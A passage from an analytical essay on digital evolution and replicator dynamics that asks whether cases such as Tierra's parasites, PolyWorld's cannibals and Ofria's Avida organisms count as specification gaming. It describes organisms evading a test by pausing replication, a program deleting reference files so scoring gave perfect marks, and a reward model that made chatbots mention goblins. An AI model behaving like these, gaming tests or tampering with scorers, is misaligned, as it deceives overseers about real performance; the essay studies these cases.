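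Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. He no longer relied on how an organism behaved in a separate environment, so organisms gained nothing by pausing replication there.

This case has all the parts of specification gaming. The specification was the rule for deleting mutants, and the intended outcome was a population whose replication rate didn't improve. The organisms satisfied the rule, but their replication rate improved anyway. Lehman and colleagues list the story under misspecified fitness functions, but the rule didn't give organisms a score to increase. It was closer to a minimal criterion, like the colour rule in Chromaria, because a mutant only had to avoid being faster than its parent and gained nothing from being any slower.

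The organisms gamed the test but not reproduction, because they did leave more descendants than their slower competitors. In the Lego example, the arm gamed the same reward formula that drove its learning. In Ofria's experiment, the organisms gamed something separate from what drove their evolution. Playing dead could spread because it let faster replicators survive, but it counts as gaming because of the filter.

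Without the filter, a mutant that performs a useful task and replicates faster would be ordinary in Avida, and in Lenski and colleagues' experiment it was what the researchers hoped for. Its speed became a problem only when Ofria decided to forbid faster replication and wrote a rule that he thought would prevent it.

Tierra's parasites had no such rule to get around, because nobody had written a check meant to stop them. Yaeger meant his energy charges to balance and they didn't, which makes them closer to Ofria's filter. But a newborn's free energy didn't help an animal appear to be something it wasn't.

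Organisms may still be able to game Tierra's reaper. It moves an organism away from death when the organism correctly executes either of two difficult instructions, and Ray describes its effect as removing programs that are "fundamentally flawed". An organism could delay its death by repeating those instructions, even if the repetition did nothing to make it work better. If Ray had meant the reaper's queue to measure how well a program works, that would be gaming, even though Tierra has no fitness function. This exploit would differ from parasitism, and it still would not game reproduction.

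## Does selection in these worlds maximise anything?

Sims's software measured each creature's speed, and breeding from the fastest made later generations faster. If reproduction is an implicit objective in Tierra or PolyWorld, selection there should also reliably raise some quantity, such as the average copying speed or the average number of offspring. The quantity need not appear in the code. If there is no such quantity, it is hard to say what the objective is.

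### When fitness stays constant

The usual mathematical description of selection acting alone, without mutation or luck, is the replicator equation. Let $x_i$ be the share of the population that belongs to type $i$, and let $f_i$ be that type's fitness, meaning the rate at which each of its members makes copies. The average rate in the whole population is $\bar f=\sum_j x_j f_j$. Suppose the soup is full, so that every newborn replaces another organism picked at random. The share of each type then changes according to

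$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\,(f_i-\bar f)$$

A type's share of the population grows if it copies itself faster than average, and shrinks if it copies itself more slowly. *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) calls the difference between a type's fitness and the average its "excess fitness".

Suppose three programs make 1, 2 and 3 copies per unit of time, and each makes up a third of the soup. The average is 2, so the slowest program's share falls, the fastest's rises, and the middle one's briefly stays the same. But the average rises as the fastest program spreads, so the middle program is soon below average and its share falls too. Eventually the fastest program makes up almost all of the soup, and the average is close to 3.

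The same thing happens with any number of types as long as their fitnesses stay constant, because the average then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt}=\sum_i x_i\,(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

The right-hand side is the variance, which measures how much the types differ in fitness. A variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls, and it stops rising only when all the remaining types are equally fit.

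Some digital worlds come close to meeting the condition, which gives some support to the idea of an implicit objective. In Avida's default set-up, an organism's copying speed doesn't depend on what its neighbours are doing, so faster copiers should displace slower ones and raise the average copying speed.

### What Fisher's theorem adds

In 1930 Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, that the rate of increase in a population's mean fitness equals its genetic variance in fitness. This looks like the result above without the condition that fitnesses stay constant. If that is right, selection would raise mean fitness in every world, including Tierra.

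Biologists have known for a long time that it doesn't. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, points out that Fisher himself constructed an example in which the mean fitness of an evolving population falls. In 1972 George Price suggested a way to make sense of this. On his reading, the theorem is exactly true, but it covers only part of the change in mean fitness. For organisms that copy themselves without mating, the whole change is

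$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt}=\sum_i x_i\,(f_i-\bar f)^2+\sum_i x_i\,\frac{df_i}{dt}$$

Fisher's theorem is about the first sum, the rate at which mean fitness would change if every type kept its present fitness and only the shares changed. The second sum is the contribution from changes in the fitnesses themselves. It is zero when they are constant, but otherwise it can be negative and large enough to make mean fitness fall. *Geometry of the Fitness Surface and Trajectory Dynamics of Replicator Systems* (2026) describes Fisher's claim as a postulate and not a proven theorem. That is fair if the claim is that mean fitness never falls, but not if it is about the first sum.

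Mating can also stop selection from maximising mean fitness. Offspring inherit new combinations of genes, in which a gene that helped a parent may do harm. Birch cites a 1964 model in which mean fitness falls even though each combination of genes has a constant fitness. This matters for PolyWorld, whose animals mix their genomes when they mate.

### Hosts and parasites

Tierra's parasites need other organisms' copy procedures, so how well they do depends on how common hosts are. A simple model can represent this. Let $h$ be the hosts' share of the soup. Hosts always have fitness 1, and parasites have fitness $3h$. A rare parasite among hosts therefore copies itself three times as fast as they do, which is a bigger advantage than the real parasites had, and a parasite with no hosts around can't copy itself at all. Mean fitness is

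$$\bar f=h\cdot 1+(1-h)\cdot 3h=4h-3h^2$$

The soup starts with hosts and a trace of parasites, so $h$ is almost 1 and so is mean fitness. As the parasites spread, mean fitness rises to a peak of 4/3 at $h=2/3$. Each parasite then still has a fitness of 2, twice that of a host, so the parasites keep spreading. But each new parasite makes copying harder for the other parasites, and this loss now outweighs the gain from having more fast copiers, so mean fitness falls. The population settles at $h=1/3$, where hosts and parasites are equally fit and mean fitness is back to 1.

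So selection raised this population's mean fitness to the highest possible value and then lowered it to where it started. Nothing interfered with selection, and the fitter type gained at every step.

The two sums above show how this fits with Fisher's theorem. When hosts are half the soup, their fitness is 1 and the parasites' is 1.5. The variance in fitness is 0.0625, so Fisher's part of the change is positive, as it must be. The other part is $-0.1875$, because the parasites' fitness falls as the hosts disappear. The total is $-0.125$.

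For cases like ours, Birch rejects attributing the first number to selection and the second to a change in the environment, because selection itself causes that change. The hosts are disappearing because parasites are outcompeting them. The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested reading the theorem as a claim about selection in a constant environment, but Birch replies that selection can't act in a constant environment when it changes how common each type is.

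The real parasites also compete with their hosts for space, and other kinds of parasite might do more direct damage. Suppose hosts have fitness $0.5+0.5h$, so that they copy themselves more slowly as parasites become common. The two types are then equally fit when $0.5+0.5h=3h$, which gives $h=0.2$ and a mean fitness of 0.6. The average organism now copies itself 40 per cent more slowly than the hosts did before parasites appeared.

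Outcomes like this also occur in other models. Under frequency-dependent selection, a variant's success depends on how common it and its rivals are. According to Birch, researchers have studied this kind of selection for more than fifty years and found that mean fitness doesn't reliably rise and is rarely at its maximum when evolution reaches equilibrium. In some models, evolution settles at a point where fitness is at a minimum.

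### A quantity that does go up

Mean fitness is only one candidate, and in the host and parasite model it is possible to find a quantity that always rises. Only the difference between a type's fitness and the average matters in the replicator equation, so we can subtract the same amount from everyone without affecting which types spread. In the first version of the model, subtract $2h$. Hosts then have an adjusted fitness of $1-2h$ and parasites have $h$. The hosts are still ahead or behind by exactly as much as before, but the adjusted mean is

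$$h(1-2h)+(1-h)h=2h-3h^2$$

This keeps rising from $-1$, when the soup is full of hosts, to $1/3$ at the resting point. It also rises if the population starts with too few hosts.

The trick works because the adjustment turned the contest into a potential game. A potential game has a single function, the potential, whose slope in the direction of each type gives that type's fitness. Selection always moves the population uphill on that function. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) describes a general version of Fisher's theorem for this case, in which the potential rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness.

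The simplest potential games are partnership games, where each type gains as much from meeting another as the other gains from meeting it. *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* (2017) notes that in these games the potential is mean fitness, up to a constant factor, so mean fitness can't fall. The host-parasite game isn't a partnership game, because parasites gain from hosts and hosts gain nothing back. After the subtraction, though, hosts and parasites each get 1 from meeting the other, and hosts lose 1 from meeting each other, so the adjusted payoffs do form a partnership game.

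With two types, selection always climbs some function, because the population can only move along a line between all hosts and all parasites, and we can draw a hill on that line with its top wherever the population comes to rest. But this function is a poor candidate for an implicit objective. The adjusted fitnesses aren't the copying rates of any organisms, and a host's is negative whenever hosts make up more than half the soup. We also worked out which way the population moves and then chose a function that rises in that direction, so selection can't fail to meet an objective defined this way.

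### When no such function exists

Even this kind of objective can disappear when there is a third type, a host that is immune to parasites but copies itself more slowly because its defence uses extra instructions. Tierra's hyper-parasites were slowed slightly in this way, since they measured themselves again before every copy. As in rock-paper-scissors, parasites spread among ordinary hosts, immune hosts spread among parasites, and ordinary hosts spread among immune ones once parasites are rare and the defence is no longer useful.

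Let $h$, $p$ and $m$ be the shares of ordinary hosts, parasites and immune hosts. In the simplest version, a type's fitness is 1, plus the share of the type it beats, minus the share of the type that beats it:

$$f_h=1+m-p,\qquad f_p=1+h-m,\qquad f_m=1+p-h$$

Suppose the soup is 60 per cent ordinary hosts with fitness 0.8, 30 per cent parasites with fitness 1.5 and 10 per cent immune hosts with fitness 0.7. The parasites are spreading quickly, which will soon favour immune hosts, and the spread of immune hosts will in turn favour ordinary hosts. Mean fitness is 1 for this mixture and every other, because whatever one type gains from an encounter the other loses. Selection therefore keeps changing the population without changing its mean fitness.

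The product $h\,p\,m$ also stays constant, so the population moves around a closed loop back to its starting mixture. No quantity that depends only on the mixture can rise all the way around the loop, because it must return to its starting value when the mixture does. The kind of adjustment that worked for the two-type model can't help here, because subtracting the same amount from everyone doesn't change the loop.

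Selection can still maximise a quantity when three types beat each other in a cycle. If a type gains more from a win than it loses from a defeat, the population spirals in towards equal shares, and the product of the three shares rises. So whether selection maximises anything depends on the exact payoffs. In other models the population settles into a repeating cycle in which mean fitness goes up and down. *Geometry of the Fitness Surface and Trajectory Dynamics of Replicator Systems* finds that on such a cycle the mean fitness, averaged over time, stays constant.

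Whether a parasite in this model succeeds depends on what is around it. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, a thesis on evolving virtual creatures like those of Sims, argues more generally that superiority is always relative to a certain set of opponents. Someone who watched only the period in which parasites overtook hosts might conclude that selection was improving the population, but over a full cycle the population returns to where it was.

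Real digital worlds have many more than three types, and new ones keep appearing. *Evolved digital ecosystems* (Olson, 2013) describes such a community as a dynamic steady state, in which new species constantly emerge and established ones die out while the number of species stays roughly constant. The equations above can't capture this because they fix the list of types at the start.

### Survival of the flattest

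The discussion so far has been theoretical and has left out mutation. Mutation matters even in Avida, where fitness is close to constant and the case for an implicit objective looked strongest.

*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) reports an experiment in which Claus Wilke and colleagues founded two populations from each of 40 different ancestors. The two populations lived in identical conditions, except that one had a mutation rate four times as high as the other. After 1,000 generations, the organisms that had evolved at the low rate tended to copy themselves faster. The difference was more than 50 per cent in 12 of the 40 pairs, and more than tenfold in two of those 12.

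Wilke and colleagues then competed the two organisms in each of these 12 pairs against each other at a range of mutation rates. The faster organism always won at low rates, but at high rates the slower one always drove it extinct. In one pair, the outcome switched at about 1.25 mutations per genome.

The slower organisms won because their programs could survive more errors. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, describe the growth of a strain, meaning an organism together with its mutated descendants, as the product of two numbers:

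$$\text{growth rate}=\sigma\,e^{-\alpha\mu}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the copying speed, $\mu$ is the mutation rate, and $\alpha$ measures how easily a mutation breaks the program. The exponential is the fraction of offspring that still work. In their example, strain A copies itself 10 per cent faster than B, but its $\alpha$ is 0.4 and B's is 0.2. At a mutation rate of 0.1, A grows at 1.06 and B at 0.98. At a mutation rate of 1, A grows at 0.74 and B at 0.82. They grow equally fast at a mutation rate of about 0.48.

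A sits on a high, narrow peak of the fitness landscape and B on a lower, flatter one, so most of B's mutants are nearly as fit as B, while most of A's are much less fit than A. B can therefore outcompete A, an effect Wilke and colleagues called survival of the flattest. Even a single slow mutant can invade a population of faster copiers. In Wilke's simulations of RNA, such a mutant had a chance of taking over as long as the strain descended from it could outgrow the established one, and its own copying speed made little difference.

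In these contests, selection maximised roughly the growth rate of the whole strain. Treating copying speed as Avida's implicit objective would have predicted the wrong winner at high mutation rates. Restating the objective as leaving the most working descendants fits the result. It also means that the same program can be the better or worse of a pair depending on the mutation rate, which is a setting chosen by the experimenter and is not a reward.

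In the experiment by Clune and colleagues, mutation rates evolved downwards, seemingly under the same pressure for working offspring. Wilke's organisms couldn't lower their mutation rates, so selection favoured programs that tolerated errors. It isn't clear how these programs did so. Junk code can shield a program from mutations, but Wilke and Adami report that organisms with a fixed genome length also became more robust, usually by giving up some speed.

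### Stringmol

In the host and parasite model, selection lowered the average copying rate, but the population survived. Selection can also favour faster copiers until the population goes extinct.

In the model, hosts could always copy themselves. Suppose instead that organisms can only copy one another, so a host also needs to meet a host to be copied. Hosts then have fitness $h$, their share of the population, and parasites have $3h$. Parasites are always three times as fit as hosts, so $h$ falls towards zero, and so does mean fitness, $3h-2h^2$. If organisms also die at a steady rate, deaths eventually outnumber births.

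This is close to what happens in Stringmol, a world that Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) used to study parasites in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*. Its organisms are strings of instructions, and when two strings bind, one can run a program that copies the other. The researchers set no task or fitness measure. A parasite is a string that a replicator can copy but that can't copy the replicator. Parasites appear almost at once. They don't need a copying program, so they can be much shorter than replicators and take less time to copy.

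In early experiments any string could meet any other, and the populations quickly evolved to extinction. Hickinbotham and colleagues then put the strings on a grid where they could react only with their neighbours. Parasites on a grid kill off the replicators near them and leave empty cells, which replicators from elsewhere can reach before parasites do. The grid helped, but 12 of 20 runs still died out, and the other eight were running after two million time steps.

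A laboratory experiment with RNA gave a similar result. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) reports that more frequent mixing of the droplets that held the molecules reduced both the amount and the diversity of host RNA.

In the Stringmol runs that survived, replicators didn't simply become faster. In most of those runs, reaction times increased during the second half. One cause was self-scan, in which the copying string first overwrites itself with its own code, which changes nothing, and then copies its partner. The scan adds the same time for every partner, which removes much of a parasite's advantage. Suppose copying takes one step per instruction, and a replicator has 60 instructions while a parasite has 20, so the parasite gets copied three times as fast. If every reaction starts with a 60-step scan, the totals are 120 steps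 for the replicator and 80 for the parasite, and the parasite gets copied only one and a half times as fast.

Later replicators also checked their partners by passing control to the partner string partway through the copying program. Copying went ahead only if the partner had the code to pass control back. In the run that Hickinbotham and colleagues studied most closely, these checks became so elaborate that only 323 of 5,671 reactions involved copying a parasite. With few parasites left, the defences were no longer worth the time they took. Replicators lost them and became shorter, and new parasites appeared.

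This resembles the cycle of hosts, parasites and immune hosts, except that each new parasite came from a mutated replicator and not from the previous parasites. Copying speed went down as well as up. Population size generally grew over the runs that survived, which might make it a better candidate for a quantity that selection raises, but in this run it dropped at the end when the parasites returned.

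### Philosophers on maximising fitness

Many biologists who study animal behaviour nevertheless assume that selection maximises fitness, and they do good work on that basis. Birch quotes textbooks that say so outright and population geneticists who think the idea is misleading. He argues that part of the trouble is that "maximise" can mean four things.

Two of the claims are about a population's mean fitness. One is that evolution settles only where mean fitness is at a peak, and the other is that selection always raises mean fitness, whether or not it reaches a peak. The host and parasite model is a counterexample to both, since its mean fitness falls after reaching 4/3 and settles at 1.

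The other two claims are about individuals. One is that evolution comes to rest only at what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, where every organism is doing the best it can with the options available, given what the others are doing. The other is that selection pushes the population towards such a point. Birch points out that mean fitness can be low even when an organism is doing the best it can in this sense. The resting point of the host and parasite model is a Nash equilibrium, because hosts and parasites have the same fitness there and neither would do better as the other. The rock, paper and scissors model also has one, where the three types have equal shares, but the population circles around it and never gets closer. Birch (2017), in *Fitness Maximization*, argues that none of the four claims entails any of the others, so each needs its own evidence.

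Through his Formal Darwinism project, the biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify treating individual organisms as if they were trying to maximise their fitness. The project links the Price equation, which gives the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next, to the mathematics economists use for a person choosing the best of several options. Birch concludes that these links don't establish a biologically significant principle of maximisation. He recommends looking for principles that hold under certain conditions, and then showing that the conditions held when a particular trait evolved.

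This advice suits digital worlds unusually well, because a researcher can check the conditions in the code. In Avida with its default settings, the conditions seem to hold well enough that it is useful to talk of maximising, at least at low mutation rates. In Tierra, they fail as soon as there are parasites.

In *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, a chapter on two classic ideas about selection as optimisation, Okasha argues that selection pushes populations uphill only under particular conditions, and even then usually not by the steepest route. He therefore thinks it is misleading to liken selection to goal-directed choice. His book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* also distinguishes treating selection as an agent from treating an organism as one, and the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that one can be justified without the other. The distinction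 is useful here because people who speak of an implicit objective don't always say whether it belongs to the world or to the organisms in it.

If the objective belongs to the world, the whole population should get better at something, and outside special cases it doesn't. If the objective belongs to the organisms, the more modest claim is that each organism tends to act as though it were trying to leave more descendants than its current rivals. This is true of Tierra's parasites, of the hosts that resisted them, and, if we count only descendants that work, of the slow Avida organisms. This is the only sense of "objective" that the theory and the experiments reasonably support, although it provides no fixed score and can lead a whole population to extinction.

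Gardner (2019), reviewing Okasha's book, argues that a scientific concept is justified if it is useful, and that thinking of organisms as agents is useful because it helps biologists form testable hypotheses. That seems right for digital organisms too. Someone who asked what a Tierran program would do if it wanted more copies of itself might well have predicted that hosts would evolve defences. If a program then did something else, the researcher would have learned that the prediction was wrong, and would have had no reason to accuse the program of cheating.

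## Whether such cases belong on lists of specification gaming

Asking what a program would do if it wanted more copies of itself can help a researcher predict its behaviour, but people who compile lists of specification gaming need to decide whether the program gamed anything. Two collections include cases from digital evolution, and their compilers sort them differently.

### How the two collections sort the cases

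Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions. Everyone who contributed a chosen story became a co-author, including Ray and Ofria. The organisers sorted the stories into four groups. The first, misspecified fitness functions, covers cases where the fitness function rewarded something other than what the experimenters thought it did. The second, unintended debugging, covers exploits of bugs that nobody had noticed. The other two cover legitimate solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected, and results that resemble something in nature.

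Ofria's organisms that played dead are in the group for misspecified fitness functions. Tierra's parasites are in the group for convergence with biology, and so are the evolved mutation rates, which come up in the story about bloat. PolyWorld isn't in the collection.

Lehman and colleagues collected surprises, which they define as outcomes that differ significantly from what the experimenter expected. Ray had expected to spend perhaps years tinkering before anything interesting happened, so he was surprised when Tierra produced complex ecologies the first time it ran without crashing, but he was not complaining about the result. When Lehman and colleagues connect their collection to AI safety, they point to the misspecified fitness functions, not the parasites.

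Krakovna's list should be stricter, because its entries are meant to fit DeepMind's definition of specification gaming. The April 2024 copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. Three involve digital organisms: the cannibals, the creatures that suffocated themselves, and Ofria's organisms, under the title "Playing dumb". An anonymous contributor suggested the cannibals through the list's online form. Fourteen entries cite Lehman and colleagues' paper, and all come from its categories of misspecified fitness functions and unintended debugging. Tierra's parasites, the evolved mutation rates and bloat are missing.

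A later copy on GitHub, titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has entries up to 2023. It lists the same three cases and still omits Tierra. Neither copy treats Tierra's parasites as gaming, and neither do Lehman and colleagues. The dispute is over the cannibals and the suffocating creatures.

The later copy gives an intended goal and a misspecified goal for most cases. For the cannibals, the intended goal is to survive and reproduce "in a biologically plausible manner", and the misspecified goal is to survive and reproduce in a simulation where survival takes energy but giving birth doesn't.

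The list also has an entry for one of Sims's experiments, in which he bred creatures for jumping. Some of them touched two corners of their bodies together, which set off a bug in the collision code and threw them into the air. The intended goal in the list is to maximise jumping height, and the misspecified goal is to maximise jumping height in a physics simulator. In both entries the two goals are much the same, and the trouble comes from the simulated world.

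But Sims's software scored jumping, whereas nobody programmed PolyWorld to breed the animals that were best at surviving and reproducing. Whoever wrote the entry added that goal. The entry also says a genetic algorithm produced the cannibals. Genetic algorithms normally use a fitness function to choose what breeds, so a reader could easily misunderstand how PolyWorld works.

The later copy also contains careless mistakes. Its entry for the suffocating creatures cites the right blog post but describes the cannibals' behaviour, apparently because someone pasted the wrong text. The evidence for the suffocation case was already only one line from a programmer, so the case can't do much to support an argument about what belongs on the list.

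### What a category error would be

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle illustrated the idea in 1949 with a visitor to Oxford or Cambridge who sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the university is. The university is the way these things are organised, and the visitor mistakenly expects it to be another one of them.

A false claim is different. The claim that the parasite 45aaa has 50 instructions is wrong, but it is the right sort of claim to make about a program, and we can check it by counting the instructions.

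In a borderline case, people can agree on all the facts and still not know what to call it. Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations, one circuit did this perfectly, but only at the temperature of his lab. It also performed worse when he disabled parts of the chip that weren't connected to the main circuit. Lehman and colleagues put this among the solutions that exceeded expectations, while Krakovna's list includes it as specification gaming. Either could be right, depending on whether Thompson wanted the circuit to work outside his lab.

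One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what the organism would have done if it had not gamed anything. Sims's towers would have walked. Ofria's organisms would have replicated no faster than their parents, in the test or outside it. The question is much harder to answer for Tierra's parasites. They might have copied themselves using only their own code, as the ancestor did, but neither the rules nor Ray's stated aims favoured this. The ancestor worked that way because Ray had to start with something that could reproduce alone.

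So accusing the parasites of gaming reproduction does seem to be a category error. "Reproduction" in Tierra summarizes what happens when organisms run, copy and die under Ray's rules. It is not another rule that the parasites could follow in letter but not in spirit.

The cannibals' case is different because we can say what Yaeger wanted instead: animals that lived on energy their world had supplied. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the cannibals gamed something, even if the answer is no because they reproduced perfectly well.

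The definition of specification gaming requires intentions only of whoever wrote the specification, so an organism can game a specification without having any. Someone might object that only a creature with intentions can cheat, but Sims's towers had none either, and hardly anyone minds calling them specification gaming.

### Two rewards

The informal definition leaves room for argument about what the specification is, so a formal one may help. In 2022, Joar Skalse and his colleagues published a formal definition of reward hacking, a common name for specification gaming when the specification is a reward. They designed it for agents that learn from reward, and it needs two reward functions. The agent trains on the proxy reward, $\tilde R$, while the true reward, $R$, represents what the designer cares about.

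A policy is an agent's way of choosing its actions. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect to collect under $R$. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi)<J_{\tilde R}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_R(\pi)>J_R(\pi')$$

Going from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like an improvement by the proxy but makes things worse by the true reward.

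Take the Lego arm, with made-up numbers. The proxy reward is 1 whenever the red block's bottom face is high enough, and the true reward is 1 when the red block is on the blue one. An arm that stacks the blocks half the time averages 0.5 on both. An arm that always flips the red block averages 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward.

Skalse and his colleagues also proved that hackability is very hard to avoid. If the agent can choose any policy, including ones that act at random, two rewards are hackable unless one gives every policy the same score or both rank all policies in the same order.

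This matters for the lists because a case that has both rewards easily passes the test. If someone invents a true reward for a world after the fact, such as "reproduce plausibly", the pair will nearly always count as hackable under the definition. So the useful question is whether both rewards existed from the start.

We can apply the definition to digital organisms by treating a genome as a policy, any score or test in the code as the proxy, and what the researchers wanted as the true reward.

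| Case | Proxy reward in the code | True reward | Did the proxy go up as the true reward went down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra's parasites | None | A soup that grows more diverse and complex | No proxy to go up |
| PolyWorld's cannibals | None once the population sustained itself | Lifelike animals | No proxy to go up |
| Evolved mutation rates in Avida | Extra speed for each rewarded logic operation | Adaptation over thousands of generations | No, both ended low |
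| Playing dead in Avida | Surviving the isolated test | Replicating no faster than the parent | Yes |

Playing dead is the only one of these cases that counts as specification gaming. The proxy can be defined as 1 for a mutant that survives the test and 0 for one that the software deletes, and the true reward as minus the percentage by which the mutant outpaces its parent in the normal environment. A mutant that is 1 per cent faster everywhere fails the test, so its proxy is 0 and its true reward is −1. A mutant that is 50 per cent faster but stops replicating during the test has a proxy of 1 and a true reward of −50. The second mutant scores higher on the proxy but much lower on the true reward, which reflects what Ofria cared about.

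The mutation rates would also qualify if the proxy were the number of descendants over 40 generations, but nobody wrote that proxy into the experiment.

One could fill the gaps for Tierra and PolyWorld the same way, with the number of descendants as the proxy. Tierra's parasites still don't fit well, since Ray's one comparison suggests that they helped keep the soup diverse. The definition also compares policies in a single fixed environment, whereas the parasites' own success changes how many hosts are left to copy them.

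Of these, the cannibals come closest to being a real case of specification gaming, because Yaeger wanted lifelike animals before he saw the cannibals. They fall short because he wrote no score to represent that goal.

### Reasons to leave the cannibals out

The main reason to leave such cases off these lists is that people use the lists as evidence. Lehman and colleagues offer their examples to show how hard it is to anticipate the behaviour that an incentive scheme will encourage. A world without an incentive scheme can't add to that evidence. If a list includes everything that spreads for reasons its programmer didn't expect, the number of entries no longer indicates how often objectives get gamed.

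The cannibals and the suffocating creatures barely inflate the list, though. They are two of its 62 entries, and the other sixty would support the same point without them. The list has other doubtful entries. One describes computer-controlled opponents in the video game *Elite Dangerous* that started using absurdly powerful weapons, apparently because a networking problem let them merge the properties of different weapons. The later copy of the list gives the type of AI as "Unknown", and it isn't clear that anything was being optimised.

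A more practical worry is that listing Yaeger's cannibals as specification gaming suggests the wrong remedy. Readers learn from Sims's towers to check what a score really measures. If they think the cannibals are the same sort of case, they might look for a better objective. Yaeger had no objective to improve and had to fix the simulation's energy accounting instead.

Lists of specification gaming also need doubtful cases less than they used to. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a case in which the faulty objective is easy to find. Several versions of ChatGPT had started to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. According to OpenAI, it had built a reward model, a program that scores outputs, to give its AI a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures than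 to similar ones that didn't, so the models in training learned to mention them. OpenAI then trained new models on some of those outputs, which spread the habit further.

The goblins were copied from one model to the next, a little like a successful genotype. They count as reward hacking because OpenAI wrote a reward for one thing and got another, not because they were copied. PolyWorld's cannibals involve no such mismatch between a written reward and its result.

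### Reasons to keep them

The best reason to keep these cases on the lists is that the boundary between a score and the world it operates in matters less in practice than in theory. Krakovna and colleagues count simulator bugs because the designers had assumed something false, which they note can also happen outside simulators. They give the example of a traffic-optimising system whose designers might wrongly assume that the routing software has no security holes.

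Yaeger's mistake was of this kind, and it resembles an accepted case of specification gaming that Lehman and colleagues describe. Cheney and colleagues evolved simulated soft robots made of small cells, and their simulator saved time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Some robots evolved to have so few cells, and therefore such long time steps, that their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the software detected it. The software then pushed the cells back up with a force that the robot hadn't generated, so the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. Cheney and colleagues had to raise the minimum size, change how the software calculated the time step, and add damping.

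Free energy helped the robots move and the cannibals breed, and in both experiments someone had to find and fix the flaw that supplied it. A programmer who wants to know what can go wrong in a simulator would learn as much from either case. Lehman and colleagues advise people in this field to look for ways an agent could exploit seemingly innocuous design decisions, and that advice applies whether or not the simulator scores its agents.

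A defender of the entry can also point out that entries on the list are often there because of the way a goal was achieved. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko won a naval wargame competition two years in a row by exploiting loopholes in its rules, for example by building a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships. In the later copy of the list, the intended goal is to win while playing within the "spirit of the game". Eurisko did win, so the only objection is to how it won. If that is enough for inclusion, reproducing in an implausible way might be enough too.

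I don't think this comparison does much to justify listing the cannibals, because the competition at least had an explicit way to win. It may be a better argument against listing Eurisko, since Lenat presumably wanted to win and did.

A list of specification gaming clearly shouldn't include every case that surprised its designer. Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients, rewarding them for covering more of the trail and penalizing them for stepping off it. The organisms couldn't sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best ones to take one step too many. One organism evolved to count its steps and stopped exactly at the end, earning a perfect score. This surprised the researchers, but it was what they had asked for. Including such cases would turn the list into a collection of surprises, which Lehman and colleagues had already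 compiled.

### Sorting by where the flaw is

A compromise would be to keep the cannibals on the lists but label them as unintended exploitation of an environment. This label would mean that the organisms benefited from a mistake in the design of their world, without implying that anyone had given them an objective.

Krakovna and colleagues already provide most of what such a label needs by distinguishing three difficulties: capturing the human idea of a task in a reward function, avoiding mistaken assumptions about the task's setting, and preventing reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the reward itself.

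Sims's falling towers belong with the first difficulty, since average speed was a poor measure of walking. His creatures that jumped by hitting themselves belong with the second, because the measure was reasonable but the physics was broken. In an experiment on automatic program repair, one evolved program did something that looks like tampering. The researchers scored each program by comparing its output with the correct output, stored in text files. The program deleted those files, and with nothing to compare against, the scoring code gave every program perfect marks.

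The cannibals fit the second description, except that their case involves no reward, only a mistaken assumption about energy. The suffocating creatures probably fit it in the same way. The parasites don't fit any of the three, because Ray deliberately let organisms run one another's code. Playing dead should stay under specification gaming. It also involves a mistaken assumption, that organisms would behave in the test as they did outside it, but that assumption was built into a rule for deleting mutants.

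The mutation rates don't belong under the new label either. Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to a badly specified task, not a flaw in the learning algorithm. In Avida the problem was short-sighted selection, not the task rewards, and Lehman and colleagues add that it goes away when evolution isn't forced to focus on short-term gains in fitness. The introduction to the later copy of Krakovna's list similarly reserves the term for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

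Lehman and colleagues' category of unintended debugging comes close to the compromise label. They describe it as organisms reaching high scores by exploiting bugs, but they value these cases for revealing hidden faults, as the cannibals did for Yaeger, and that doesn't depend on a score.

Applying the new label still requires knowing what the designer got wrong. That is easy for PolyWorld, because Yaeger described the mistake and his fix, but it would be hard for a world whose author never wrote down what the rules were supposed to do.

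Changing the label on the cannibals' entry wouldn't be enough, because it also treats edible children as the main benefit of their behavior. A more accurate entry would describe the births that took no energy and the mates that were always nearby.
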